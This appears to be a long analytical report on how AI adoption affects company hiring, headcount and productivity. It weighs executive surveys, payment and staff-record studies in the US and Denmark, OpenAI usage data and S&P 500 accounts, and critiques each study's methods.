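Employees and executives largely agree about growth. Employees' answers imply 1.4% more output and executives' answers imply 1.1%. They disagree about who will produce it, and employees in effect predicted that growth would come with extra hiring.

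Executives probably know more than employees about hiring plans because they set the budgets. Employees may not know of a plan to leave vacancies unfilled, and if two-thirds of the reduction comes that way, most of them won't experience it as a job loss. It mainly affects applicants, whom the survey doesn't cover. Neither group can know future demand, so employees could still turn out to be right if executives underestimate how much customers will buy when AI makes a product cheaper or better.

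### How finance chiefs explain the gains

Another survey from the same winter covered fewer companies but asked in more detail how companies benefit from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers. According to the paper's March version, most responded between 11 November and 16 December 2025 and the rest by mid-January. The median company had 118 employees and revenue of $46m, and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026.

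Baslandze and colleagues measure productivity in two ways. They asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and the average answer was an increase of 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. This method gives a productivity gain of only 0.6% for 2025 and an expected gain of 1.8% for 2026.

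They think the gap exists because people learn to use the tools and work faster before revenue rises, as happened with computers in the 1980s and 1990s. They point out that the gains executives reported directly for 2025 are close to the gains their revenue forecasts imply for 2026. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both numbers come from the same people at the same time, and someone enthusiastic about AI will give a high figure for each.

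The same gap has at least three other possible explanations. Employees may save time without producing anything more to sell. Companies may pass the savings on through lower prices, in which case revenue understates what staff produce. Or executives may overrate the gains, like the developers in METR's first trial, who believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The payback depends on which explanation is right. If the gains are only delayed, companies will earn the money in a year or two, but if companies have lowered their prices, the money has already gone to their customers.

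Even the lower measure looks high compared with what companies spend. Executives expected AI to add 1.8% on average in 2026. For a company with the median revenue of $46m, that would mean about $830,000 in extra revenue from spending of $35,000. Not all of that revenue would be profit, and the spending figure excludes the hours that staff spend learning. Still, a finance chief who believed in a return of more than twenty to one would presumably spend more than $300 per employee.

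**Large and small companies.** Companies with at least 500 employees and smaller ones both expected AI to add about 1.8% to revenue in 2026. The large ones expected to cut employment by 0.7%, and the small ones expected to raise it by about 0.1%. This difference in employment accounts for nearly all of the gap between their implied productivity gains, which were 2.4% for large companies and 1.6% for small ones. By these estimates, the additional productivity at large companies comes from labour substitution, not faster growth. Small companies have less to gain from cutting jobs. At a company with 40 employees, 0.7% of staff is less than one job, and if AI takes over half of the bookkeeping, the company probably gives its two bookkeepers other work.

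The executives' answers, weighted to match the American economy, imply about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026 because of AI (95% confidence interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of employment. Finance and high-skill services account for about three-quarters of the loss, which is closer to what one would expect of AI than the British pattern.

The estimate is also a useful check on the layoff counts. If a third of the 500,000 came from existing staff leaving, as British executives expected, that would be around 170,000 people, not far from the 142,393 cuts Challenger counted through November 2026, although the similarity may well be luck. If the executives did what they intended, a count of layoffs will have missed most of the 500,000.

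**Which jobs.** When asked in an open question which roles AI would replace, half of the executives said none and 44% named some. Baslandze and colleagues sorted these replies by occupation and, for each one, divided the number of companies that expected AI to replace it by the number that expected AI to help it. The ratio is 2.0 for office and administrative support, 0.8 for business and finance occupations such as accounting, 0.6 for computing, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for management. More companies therefore expected AI to help than to replace in every kind of knowledge work except clerical work, whose share of employment executives expected to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. These executives are themselves managers, mostly in finance.

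**Where the gains come from.** Baslandze and colleagues also asked companies why they had invested in AI. Companies that rated developing or improving products as a very important reason expected implied productivity growth in 2026 to be 1.2 percentage points higher than other companies did. The difference was 1.1 points for reaching and serving customers and 0.4 points for reducing labour costs, though the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

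This evidence for the growth outcome is weaker than it looks. Implied productivity is revenue growth minus employment growth, so it will tend to be high at companies that use AI to sell more, while savings without extra sales raise it only through job cuts. The reasons and sector differences together explain only 13% of the variation between companies in 2026. Some of the new customers must also come from rivals. The link between reaching customers and productivity is weaker when larger companies are given more weight, which suggests that it is mainly a small-company effect.

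**Little capital deepening.** The standard formula for how much extra equipment adds to output per worker is

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + everything else

where α is capital's share of income, about 0.3. With α at 0.3, capital per worker has to rise by 1% to add 0.3% to output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues find that capital accounts for only about 15% of the expected gain, so of a gain of 1.8%, less than 0.3 points comes from equipment. In the information technology boom of the 1990s, capital and other improvements contributed about equally.

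The difference comes mostly from who owns the equipment. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of small companies' AI spending and 54% of large companies'. The computers are in Microsoft's or Google's data centres, and the user rents them as a running cost. Users can stop paying if the gains don't appear. Suppliers therefore carry most of the risk that the investment won't pay back, because they have already bought the chips and their customers have signed up only for months.

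### Chief executives in the consultancies' polls

The most recent figures come from the accounting and consulting firm EY, which polled 1,200 chief executives in 21 countries in August and September 2026 and published the results on 1 October. *AI will drive growth at lower headcount, CEOs believe* (Human Resources Director, 2026) takes its headline from the Canadian results. Of the chief executives of large Canadian companies, 46% thought that many companies would reach their long-term growth targets with a smaller workforce than they have now.

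That would be growth and substitution at once, like the 90-person version of the company in the first section. But the question was about "many companies", and a chief executive can agree without planning to cut anyone. The Canadian sample is also probably small. If respondents were spread evenly over the 21 countries, each country would have 57, giving a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

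Four in five chief executives worldwide expected AI to affect roles, skills and the organisation of work more than the size of the workforce over the next three years. This is compatible with quite large job cuts, since an executive who expected to redesign every job in the company and eliminate a tenth of them would give the same answer.

EY sells advice on this kind of reorganisation, which is a reason to treat both the questions it asks and the results it promotes with care. In May, fewer chief executives than before expected AI to reduce hiring. Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring* (2026) quoted Andrea Guerzoni of EY's strategy arm, who saw the real risk as a growing skills gap that companies would have to close by investing in retraining.

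Some of EY's results are less favourable to AI, which makes them more persuasive. EY's *AI zapewnia wzrost produktywności* (2026), a Polish release about the autumn poll, reports that half of the chief executives named AI as a main cause of significant productivity growth. Nearly half put the gains back into growth, innovation or transformation, but 23% found that complexity, regulation and new work absorbed them. In the 100-person company, this is the case where staff save time but the company gets no return on the $1m it spends. Neely (2026), in *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook*, reports from the same poll that only 16% had both a detailed, real-time view of what AI cost them and high confidence in the return.

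In a KPMG poll of 400 American chief executives, 53% planned reductions in some areas (Lichtenberg, *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K*, 2026), while nearly nine in ten expected to hire more workers (International Business Times, *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI*, 2026). Both figures are accurate, so at least four in ten must have given both answers. They may have meant fewer people in accounts and more in sales. Without the net change in headcount, nobody can tell whether the chief executives expected to employ more people or fewer overall.

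In IBM's 2024 annual survey, 49% of chief executives expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. When IBM polled 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026, only 10% reported that advanced AI was primarily driving growth, according to Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026). The questions were worded slightly differently, and "primarily" is a high bar, but the shortfall is too large for either to explain.

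### What an executive can know

Survey answers are good evidence of intentions because executives decide whether to fill vacancies. Yotzov and colleagues also checked past forecasts by executives on the central banks' panels. Over about a decade, when one executive expected employment to grow ten percentage points faster than another did, employment at the first executive's firm grew about five points faster. The forecasts were informative, but they exaggerated the differences between firms.

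That test covers total employment one year ahead. Nobody can run it on the effect of AI, because company records don't show how many jobs there would have been without AI. An executive who reports that AI reduced headcount by 2% is comparing actual headcount with an estimate of what it would have been. The effect is hardest to report for jobs that were never created. If a growing company used AI instead of hiring, one executive may report a large negative effect on employment, while another may report none because headcount didn't change.

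Executives also forecast only for their own company. Where they expect to win customers from one another, their sales forecasts add up to more than the economy will deliver. Yotzov and colleagues and Baslandze and colleagues both acknowledge that they leave out companies that do not exist yet, which may be the heaviest users of AI and whose hires would all be additional jobs. Neither study asked about the jobs created elsewhere when customers spend what they save from lower prices. The 0.7% therefore estimates how existing companies planned to change their own payrolls, and the effect on total employment could be smaller or have the opposite sign.

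### How AI use has changed since the answers

Nearly all the responses to the two large academic surveys date from November 2025 to January 2026, before most of the rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index. So executives who expected 1.4% over three years were extrapolating from tools that mostly drafted text.

Use has since grown very unevenly, with token spending rising sharply at the heaviest users. By July, most senior leaders in a US survey by EY (2026) were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, a problem few companies could have had when use was 1.5 hours a week. Yet the median company was still spending very little per employee in June. The finding of little effect so far may therefore have stayed true for a typical company well into 2026, though it was probably out of date within months for the heaviest users.

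The forecasts have probably become outdated faster than the reports about the past. British executives raised their expectations for both productivity and job cuts as they used AI more during 2025, and agents that finish whole tasks give them more reason to raise them again. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year from 2026. The finance chiefs expected AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026, and that forecast can be checked sooner because the year is nearly over.

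## AI adoption matched to staff records

Researchers can use data on companies' AI use and monthly staff numbers to compare AI users with similar companies, instead of relying on executives' estimates. Large studies of this kind have been done in the United States and Denmark, and their results differ. In the United States, companies that spent heavily on AI hired faster than similar companies, while those that recruited AI specialists cut back on junior hires. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use employed about as many people as those that didn't.

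All of these comparisons face a selection problem, because companies that adopt AI already differed from those that do not. A company with rising sales can afford both new software and new staff, while a company in trouble may buy AI because it wants to stop hiring. Either case would produce a link between AI and headcount even if AI had no effect on hiring.

### Payments to AI vendors joined to staff profiles

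Ramp processes card payments and bills for businesses, so its records show when a customer starts paying for AI and how much it spends. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, infers where people work from their public online profiles. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches the two sources by company web domain to produce a monthly record of 21,559 US companies from January 2021 to February 2026.

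A company counts as an adopter from the start of the first three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100 a month, which rules out one-off experiments. Kharazian and colleagues measure intensity as average monthly AI spending over those three months, divided by headcount in the month before adoption. For example, a company with 20 staff that pays $500, $600 and $700 spends $30 per employee a month. They call the top third of adopters high-intensity and the other two-thirds low-intensity. This report calls them heavy and light spenders.

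| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee a month | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |

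The figures for adopters are from the month before adoption, so they describe the companies before AI could have changed them. Adopters as a whole were larger than other companies, but the heavy spenders were much smaller. The heavy spenders were also growing more than five times as fast as companies that never adopted. Venture capitalists had backed 34% of all adopters and 9.5% of the rest.

Because of these differences, Kharazian and colleagues compare each adopter with companies in the same intensity group that adopted later, rather than relying on companies that never adopted. They use only the months before the later companies adopted, and they adjust for sector. Suppose one company adopts in January 2024 and a similar one in January 2025. During 2024 the early adopter grows from 20 people to 24 and the later one from 20 to 22. The method attributes the difference of two people, or about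 9%, to adoption. This is valid if both companies would have grown at the same rate had neither adopted, which economists call the parallel trends assumption.

### Heavy spenders grew and light spenders did not

Over the 24 months after adoption, heavy spenders employed an average of 10.2% more people than the comparison implies they otherwise would have. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 5.5% to 15%. Light spenders employed an estimated 0.6% fewer people, with an interval from 3.7% fewer to 2.6% more.

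The gap at heavy spenders widened from 2% after three months to 7% after six and about 32% after eighteen. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the delay to the time companies need to find uses for AI and build them into their routines. The gap reached 57% at 24 months, but that figure comes from the few companies that had adopted AI by early 2024, well before today's agents.

Entry-level headcount at heavy spenders rose by 12%, and the entry-level share of the workforce was 1.15 percentage points larger than it would otherwise have been. Sales headcount rose by 10.3%, administration by 7.8%, engineering by 7.3% and customer service by 6.3%. Only operations showed no clear growth. Kharazian and colleagues found no strong link between a function's exposure to AI and its growth. If AI were replacing people in the jobs it does best, customer service and engineering should have lagged well behind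 the other functions.

The information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies, was the only industry with a statistically significant gain (13.4%). The estimate for professional and technical services was positive but uncertain, and most other estimates were close to zero.

These percentages apply to small companies. The 1,664 heavy spenders had about 44,000 employees in total, and the 3,969 light spenders had about 768,000. A 10.2% gain at the heavy spenders is around 4,500 jobs, and the estimated 0.6% fall at the light spenders would offset it with a loss of around 4,600. Neither figure is a proper estimate of total jobs, because the 0.6% fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the method gives each company equal weight. Still, about 95% of employees at adopting companies worked at light spenders, where the data are compatible with a modest loss or a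 modest gain.

### Whether the heavy spenders would have grown anyway

Pre-adoption trends are the main check on the parallel trends assumption. If adopters were already pulling away from the comparison group before they bought AI, something else was driving their growth. Light spenders were on a significantly different path from never-adopters in all 11 pre-adoption months tested, and heavy spenders were in 8. The estimated gains in this comparison are larger, at 6.5% and 12.6%, and Kharazian and colleagues rightly treat them as descriptive.

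The check on earlier trends compares adopters with later adopters. It shows no statistically significant differences for light spenders, but heavy spenders differ significantly in three of 11 months. Chance alone would make about one month in 20 significant. Results in neighbouring months tend to be similar, so these three months are weaker evidence of a problem than three independent results would be. The information sector, where the gains are clearest, has no significant months. The evidence on earlier trends therefore supports a causal interpretation fairly well, though it is weakest for heavy spenders, the group with the main result.

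Flat earlier trends cannot rule out an event that starts hiring and AI spending at the same time, such as a funding round. Suppose a start-up with 27 people raises $5m in March, buys coding agents for everyone in April and recruits over the next year. A similar start-up does the same a year later. The two grow at the same pace until March, and then the first moves ahead, slowly at first because recruiting takes time. The comparison would attribute the whole gap to AI. Start-ups that have just raised money also spend more per head, so they would tend to land in the heavy group.

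The sums involved make it hard to dismiss funding rounds as an explanation for the hiring. A gain of 10.2% at a company with 27 staff is between two and three people, who cost about $340,000 a year at the heavy spenders' average salary. The company's AI bill starts at about $11,000 a year. If AI caused the hiring, each dollar spent on it led the company to add about $31 of payroll. AI spending rises after the first three months, but even at five times the initial level, the company would add about $6 of payroll per dollar. AI could lead to that much hiring at a company that uses it to launch a product it could not otherwise have built, but a funding round would do so more easily.

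*We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026), the lead author's own summary, proposes that AI lowers the fixed cost of building software, doing administrative work or supporting customers, so a small company can grow by entering lines of business that used to require several new salaries. But Kharazian also reports that a company's source of funding predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, which strengthens the case that funding is a common cause of adoption and growth.

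The main estimate adjusts only for sector. Kharazian and colleagues explain that adding controls for growth and other company characteristics did little to improve the pre-adoption checks. That is a reasonable response to concerns about differences that appear before adoption, but it doesn't address funding that arrives in the same month as adoption. The dates of funding rounds would allow a direct test of the effect of funding, by comparing companies that raised money at the same time but adopted AI at different times.

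Two features of the data could also affect the result, though probably by less. Intensity is based on headcount from before adoption, so a company that hires quickly in its first three months and buys AI for each new employee looks like a heavier spender than it is. The headcount gap after three months was only 2%, which limits this effect. Companies are also excluded in any month when they have fewer than five employees or spend less than $5,000 through Ramp, so adopters that collapse leave the sample instead of lowering the average. Later adopters in the comparison group also had to survive until they adopted, which shifts the result in the opposite direction.

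### Customers taken from rivals

Even if AI caused all of the extra hiring, the companies that adopted it could have hired more because they took customers from competitors. This is plausible for software and media companies, where the gains are clearest, because they can often do so anywhere in the country.

If the rivals are later adopters in the comparison group, the method counts the same customers twice, once as the adopter's gain and once as the rival's loss. If an adopter grows by 5% at the expense of a company that shrinks by 5%, the measured gap is about 10%. Heavy spenders average 27 staff, so they probably compete mostly with larger companies outside the comparison group, and the double counting is likely to be small. But the losses then fall on companies outside the comparison, and the study's result would be the same whether or not those companies had lost 4,500 jobs.

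Kharazian and colleagues conclude that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss". The evidence counts against the idea that companies usually shed staff soon after they start paying for AI. It cannot support the title of Kharazian's summary, because the number of jobs in the economy depends on employment at adopters' rivals as well as at the adopters themselves.

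Ramp also has a commercial interest in the finding. HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes Ramp as an AI finance platform, and its business depends on companies that grow and spend. Kharazian advises business owners who have tried AI and seen no gains to "keep at it", since the benefits take time and require a minimum level of spending. That advice assumes light spenders would grow like heavy ones if they spent more. The study doesn't test this, because the two groups are different kinds of company. However, Kharazian and colleagues also published the lack of gains at light spenders, the months that failed the check and the weak results outside the information sector, none of which helps to sell AI.

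### Fewer junior hires at companies that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, revised May 2026) reach a much less encouraging result in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using staff data from the same supplier, Revelio. They combine profiles from 281,111 US companies between 2015 and March 2025 with almost 200 million job adverts. They have no payment records, so they identify AI adopters by their adverts for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to bring generative AI into the company's work.

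They find these adverts in two steps. A keyword search for terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model" picks out about 603,000 adverts. A language model then separates the 132,000 that seek an integrator from those that only mention the technology. Any company with at least one advert for an integrator counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of companies in the sample but have 16% of its jobs. They have 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other companies.

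From 2015 to the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same path at AI adopters and other companies. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other companies. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. The gap between junior and senior employment within the same company also widened by about 9%, which could not result from a shock that hit all of a company's employees equally.

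Most of the decline came from hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than the comparison implies, while 1.1 fewer left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as about 80% of the earlier average of 5.06. That average appears to cover all companies, most of them far smaller than the adopters. By the paper's averages, an adopter hired about 15 juniors a quarter, so its junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%. The net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter is consistent with the 9% decline, since the average adopter had around 226 juniors.

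The timing of the decline doesn't fit well with AI having taken over the work. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. Before then, only about 30 companies a month were becoming adopters, so only around 500 of the 10,433 had advertised for an integrator by the end of 2022, though the main comparison treats all of them as adopters throughout. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies expected AI to do junior work soon and stopped hiring in advance, because leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. They acknowledge that they can't test this directly, and that the decline could reverse if companies overestimated AI.

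The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom and the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023 offer another explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger have several replies:

- They compare juniors and seniors within the same industry and quarter, so an industry-wide hiring slump would not produce the result.
- Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut junior jobs more than other companies after unexpected interest rate rises.
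- When they date each company's adoption from its first advert, junior employment shows no earlier divergence, starts to fall about two quarters later and is 8% lower after eight quarters.

The advert dates provide the strongest evidence, because a general slump would not start at each company only after its first advert for an AI specialist. The results by occupation are less convincing. Between 2018 and 2022, junior employment at adopters grew about 14% faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones, relative to other companies. About half of that lead had disappeared by early 2025. This pattern fits AI replacing juniors, but it also fits companies correcting for years of expansion. A company that advertises for an AI specialist may also have just decided to reorganise, which could reduce junior hiring whether or not AI does the work.

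### No visible effect in Danish workplaces

Denmark has better records than either American study could use. Employers report pay and hours to the tax authorities every month, so researchers don't depend on people updating their online profiles. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked these records to surveys of workers about chatbots. The survey from late 2024 covers about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The payroll records run to December 2024.

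Employers explicitly encouraged about 43% of the workers to use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces with and without such encouragement before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They found no differences in employment, total pay, hiring or departures, including among early-career workers. Using chatbots did not change workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The result held for daily users and for workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training.

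Chatbots did change the work itself. About 85% of users put the time they saved into other tasks, and in workplaces with active initiatives roughly 17% took on new ones, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Teachers often mentioned detecting homework written by AI. These new tasks could increase output, or they could be overhead that absorbs the gain. Humlum and Vestergaard can't tell which, because their company accounts end in 2022.

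The Danish estimates are precise, but the true effect may have been too small for them to detect. According to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, American workers reported that generative AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours from late 2024 to mid-2026. If a workplace cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, its headcount would fall by about 2%, which is roughly the smallest effect that Humlum and Vestergaard could have ruled out. The difference between their two groups would be smaller than that, because about 41% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. The Danish study therefore rules out large job losses by the end of 2024, but not a slight fall in headcount from modest time savings.

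Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports it did in the United States, but it fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as evidence that AI adoption was not the cause. But if Hosseini and Lichtinger are right that companies cut hiring in anticipation of AI, companies without chatbots could have cut it too, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. Their best evidence against this explanation is that the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark was stable at around 20% before and after ChatGPT.

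### Why the results differ

| | Kharazian and colleagues | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 21,559 US companies | 281,111 US companies | 7,000 Danish workplaces |
| Sign of adoption | Pays AI vendors three months running | Advertises for an AI integrator | Encourages staff to use chatbots |
| Comparison group | Later adopters | Companies with no such advert | Workplaces without encouragement |
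| End of data | February 2026 | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Junior or early-career staff | +12% at heavy spenders, no change at light ones | −9% after six quarters | No change |
| Other staff | Up at heavy spenders, no change at light ones | No break in the earlier trend | No change |

The two American studies reach opposite results for junior staff. Both define juniors as the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels, so company size is a more likely explanation than the definition. The heavy spenders had 27 employees on average, and a company that small usually has to add people at every level to grow. The integrator companies averaged 546 employees and hired many juniors, so they could reduce junior hiring without dismissing anyone.

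The results for light spenders partly support this explanation. They average 193 staff, which is closer to the size of the integrator companies. Their total headcount didn't change, but the entry-level share of their workforce fell by 0.5 percentage points and the share of managers rose by 0.7. The shift is in the same direction as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, but far too small to match a 9% fall in junior employment.

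The measures of adoption also select companies at different stages. Paying for a few subscriptions commits a company to very little, whereas hiring a specialist suggests that managers intend to change how the company works. The companies' motives may differ too. A start-up that buys coding agents probably wants to build its product faster, while a large company that recruits an integrator may want to save money. If so, both studies could be right about the companies they cover. In Baslandze and colleagues' study, large and small companies expected opposite changes in headcount for 2026, which is consistent with this explanation.

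The period studied probably explains more of the difference in results than the country does. Humlum and Vestergaard report that Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so rigid labour law is unlikely to have hidden an effect. But the Danish records stop in 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise text, and the heavy spenders' largest gains came more than a year after adoption.

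Hidden use of AI in the comparison group could explain a small or missing effect. If AI changes headcount by the same percentage at every company that uses it, and all adopters and 40% of the supposed non-adopters use it, the measured difference is only 60% of the true effect. Hidden use can shrink the measured effect but not reverse it, so it may help explain why the Danish result is close to zero, but not why the American studies disagree about juniors. That disagreement must come from companies responding differently or from selection in at least one of the studies.

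### How unevenly adopters use AI

A yes-or-no measure of adoption also groups together companies that use AI in very different amounts. The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI, which can observe use directly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that companies buy and manage centrally, up to March 2026. OpenAI sells the product and employed or paid all of the researchers, but the study mostly counts use and makes no claim about its effect on jobs.

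The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated for its customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew about fourfold among companies that had already adopted by June 2025, so roughly half of the growth came from existing customers. A study that records only whether a company has adopted AI would give these companies the same value in both months. Any additional effect on their staffing would appear to come from time since adoption, though it might have come from using four times as much AI. Use also accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that better products contributed more to this acceleration than each company's own learning.

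Six months after adoption, early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same company, while managers and executives sent fewer. Analysts and marketing staff were also above average. These figures cover 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, but include only people who used the product in a given week. Chatterji and colleagues don't know how many employees each group had, so they can't calculate what share of junior staff used it. Messages are also an imperfect measure of work done, because one instruction to an agent can replace many exchanges with a chatbot.

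Heavy use by juniors fits both American results. Juniors who get more done with AI may be worth hiring, as Kharazian argues in suggesting that heavy spenders look for people who know how to use it. But if the same tasks need fewer juniors, a company may hire fewer of them, as Hosseini and Lichtinger found. To separate these effects, a study would need data on each team's AI use, output and hiring over time. Data for the company as a whole could hide, for example, a shrinking customer support team and a growing product development team.

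Chatterji and colleagues also found strong selection into adoption among listed companies. In 2024, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of $2.3bn and 2,934 employees, while the median non-adopter had $210m and 424, though non-adopters might still have used a rival's product or personal accounts. Companies with higher revenue per employee were more likely to adopt the following year, even after allowing for size and industry. Among adopters, those that generated the most text per employee also had higher revenue and market value per employee. After adjusting for other company characteristics, however, the link between use and the previous year's revenue per employee could not be distinguished from zero.

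## What company accounts show

Listed companies publish audited revenue and profit every year, and nearly all report their headcount, so their accounts can show whether the gains that executives describe appear in their financial results. At the largest American companies, AI adoption up to 2025 was not associated with an increase in revenue per employee. The companies that used AI most deeply had higher profit margins, but most of them are technology companies, and some of those sell AI.

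### Scoring AI adoption from annual reports

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, followed 510 companies from 2016 to 2025. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 of the largest listed American companies. The researchers, most of them at MIT's FutureTech group, searched each company's annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for paragraphs containing terms such as "machine learning". They then had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score the paragraphs on a five-step scale:

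1. No mention of the company using AI, except perhaps as a risk or something its competitors do.
2. Exploration, such as early investment in data or training.
3. Pilot phase, with AI in particular products or processes but no emphasis on financial results.
4. Use in production, with explicit expectations of savings or revenue.
5. Deep integration, with AI at the core of the company's strategy and financial performance.

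In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, up from 5% for the two levels combined in 2022. In 2025, 45% were in the pilot phase, 15% were exploring and 18% reported no use. Half of all technology companies scored 5, accounting for two-thirds of the companies at that level.

Yu and colleagues found that average scores by industry correlated with other measures of adoption, at 0.76 for the Census Bureau's business survey and 0.87 for Ramp's payment data for 2025. These checks suggest that the score ranks industries sensibly, but they don't test whether it ranks companies correctly within an industry. Some individual scores look odd. Netflix scored 1 in every year, although it has long used machine learning to recommend what to watch, and the restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 but 1 in 2020. The score also counts older kinds of AI, so Alphabet and Nvidia already scored 5 in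 2016.

American law forbids materially false statements in annual reports, which makes them more reliable than press releases. Companies still choose what to emphasise, and investors can reward talk of AI. Yu and colleagues mention the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose more than 600% after it announced that it would become "NewBird AI". The scoring method also produces part of the result, because a company gets the top score of 5 only if it presents AI as central to its financial performance, and a profitable company is more likely to do that than one with losses.

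### More staff, but no more revenue per employee

Yu and colleagues compared each company with itself at different adoption levels, adjusting for changes that affected all companies in a given year. The table shows the difference from the same company's years at level 1. The figures are logarithms multiplied by 100. Small figures are close to percentages, but larger ones differ more (36.4 corresponds to 44%). Because logarithms can be added, each revenue row is the sum of the two rows above it.

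| | Exploration | Pilot | In production | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology companies** | | | | |
| Headcount | +7.3 | +10.0 | +24.7 | +36.4 |
| Revenue per employee | −7.4 | −9.3 | −7.7 | −7.5 |
| Revenue | −0.1 | +0.7 | +17.0 | +28.9 |
| **Other companies** | | | | |
| Headcount | −5.9 | −2.4 | −5.7 | +19.9 |
| Revenue per employee | −4.1 | −4.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Revenue | −10.0 | −6.7 | −6.9 | +19.8 |

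Technology companies that had integrated AI deeply employed about 44% more people and had about 34% more revenue than in their years without AI, but their revenue per employee did not rise. Outside technology, the few deep adopters also grew, while companies at the other three levels of AI adoption had somewhat fewer staff and lower revenue.

Yu and colleagues found no significant association between AI adoption and revenue per employee for production use and deep integration outside technology. At the exploration and pilot levels, revenue per employee was about 4% lower, a statistically significant difference, so their general conclusion of no significant association does not hold at every level of adoption. AI projects may have disrupted the work, or companies with weak sales may have been more interested in AI.

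The absence of a link also doesn't rule out a modest gain. For deep integration outside technology, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% less revenue per employee to about 8% more. That is too wide to detect a gain of 1.8%, which is what the finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected from AI in 2026.

In technology, average headcount is much higher at advanced adopters than at other companies, while in other sectors it differs little by adoption level. Yu and colleagues think this is mostly because large companies adopt first, since they have more data and can spread the fixed costs over more revenue. The estimates in the table compare each company with itself, which removes permanent differences in size, so early adoption by large companies can't fully explain them. Companies also moved up the adoption scale in the same years as they grew, and the growth may have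 paid for the AI. Yu and colleagues stress that none of their estimates is causal.

The choice of companies probably exaggerates the growth. The index changes every year, yet the sample contains only 510 companies over a decade, and Airbnb has scores from 2020 although it joined the index in 2023. The sample therefore seems to consist mainly of recent members traced back through earlier years, and companies join the index partly because their market value has risen. This favours companies like AppLovin and Palantir, two software companies that score 5.

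The data also stop before the large layoffs of early 2026. Yu and colleagues list about 30,000 job cuts at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon and 11,000 at Dell in the first quarter.

Adoption had no significant link with capital expenditure as a share of revenue either, probably because most companies rent their AI.

### Profit margins that dip before they rise

A new technology can lower a company's performance before raising it, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Companies pay for data systems, integration and reorganisation at the start, and the savings come later. Yu and colleagues find a J-curve in net profit margins (profit as a share of revenue).

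| Net profit margin | No mention | Exploration | Pilot | In production | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies, average | 14.4% | – | 12.4% | – | 17.4% |
| All companies, median | 11% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| Technology companies, difference from own level 1 (points) | – | +2.8 | +2.7 | +4.3 | +5.0 |
| Other companies, difference from own level 1 (points) | – | −1.7 | −2.7 | +2.4 | +12.6 |

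The rise at the top appears in every row, but the dip is less certain. In the simple average, which compares different companies with one another, the dip appears at technology companies. When Yu and colleagues compare each company with itself, technology companies have higher margins at the pilot stage than before adoption, and the dip appears at companies outside technology instead. Once they also allow for conditions in each sector in each year, that dip shrinks from 2.7 to 1.7 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

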